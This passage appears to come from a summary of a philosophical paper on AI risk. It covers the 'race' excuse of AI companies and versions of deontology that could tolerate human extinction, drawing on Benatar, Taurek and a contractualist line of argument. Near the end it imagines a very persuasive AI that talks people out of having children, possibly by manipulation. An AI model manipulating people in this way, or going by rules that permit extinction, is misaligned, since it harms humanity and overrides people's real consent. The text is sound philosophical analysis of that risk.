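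The sober passenger also has no time to call the police, whereas a company that believes its rivals might kill everyone could support a law that binds them all, as Yudkowsky proposes. He accepts AI researchers' claim that others would replace them if they resigned. But this supports a common rule more than it supports the researchers, because if no one can change the outcome by stopping alone, people have to stop together. Someone who uses the race as an excuse while opposing such a rule isn't trying to prevent the danger. A company would have a much better defence if it campaigned for the rule, was ready to stop when others did and could show that its work made rivals less likely to launch.

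### Deontological principles that do not condemn extinction

D'Alessandro warns that some versions of deontology are surprisingly tolerant of human extinction, even though deontology forbids killing and so might seem to guard against it. He is concerned with AI systems that people might train to follow deontological rules, but the problem lies in the rules themselves.

Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Any child will experience both pain and pleasure. If creating a person counts as causing both, then it is permissible only when the pleasures greatly exceed the pains. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, an ordinary happy life might not be good enough. Everyone would then have a duty not to have children, and humanity would die out. D'Alessandro adapts this argument from David Benatar, who concludes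 that it would be better if humans became extinct, and sooner rather than later.

A contractualist version starts from the principle that nobody may seriously harm people without their consent. A child can't consent to being born, so having one would be wrong. On Taurek's view, eight billion deaths are not a greater harm than one. Some philosophers who share this view would choose between groups by a lottery weighted by their size. D'Alessandro points out that if the choice were between extinction and the loss of half the population, the lottery would still have a one-in-three chance of selecting extinction.

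None of this permits an AI company to kill everyone. The constraint against killing still applies to each person alive, and most deontologists don't think that humanity ought to end by other means. They can also resist the argument about children. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's reply that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm. Having a child doesn't increase the child's prior risk, because the child would not otherwise exist.

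The difficulty is greater when nobody would be killed. D'Alessandro imagines an extremely persuasive AI that convinces people to stop having children. On Finneron-Burns's account, there would be nothing wrong with the resulting extinction if their choice was truly voluntary. D'Alessandro thinks it could still be a tragedy, because the AI might have manipulated them, but manipulation is hard to distinguish from very skilful persuasion. To condemn this outcome even when the persuasion is honest, a deontologist has to give some weight to the survival of humanity itself, as well as to the rights of the people alive.
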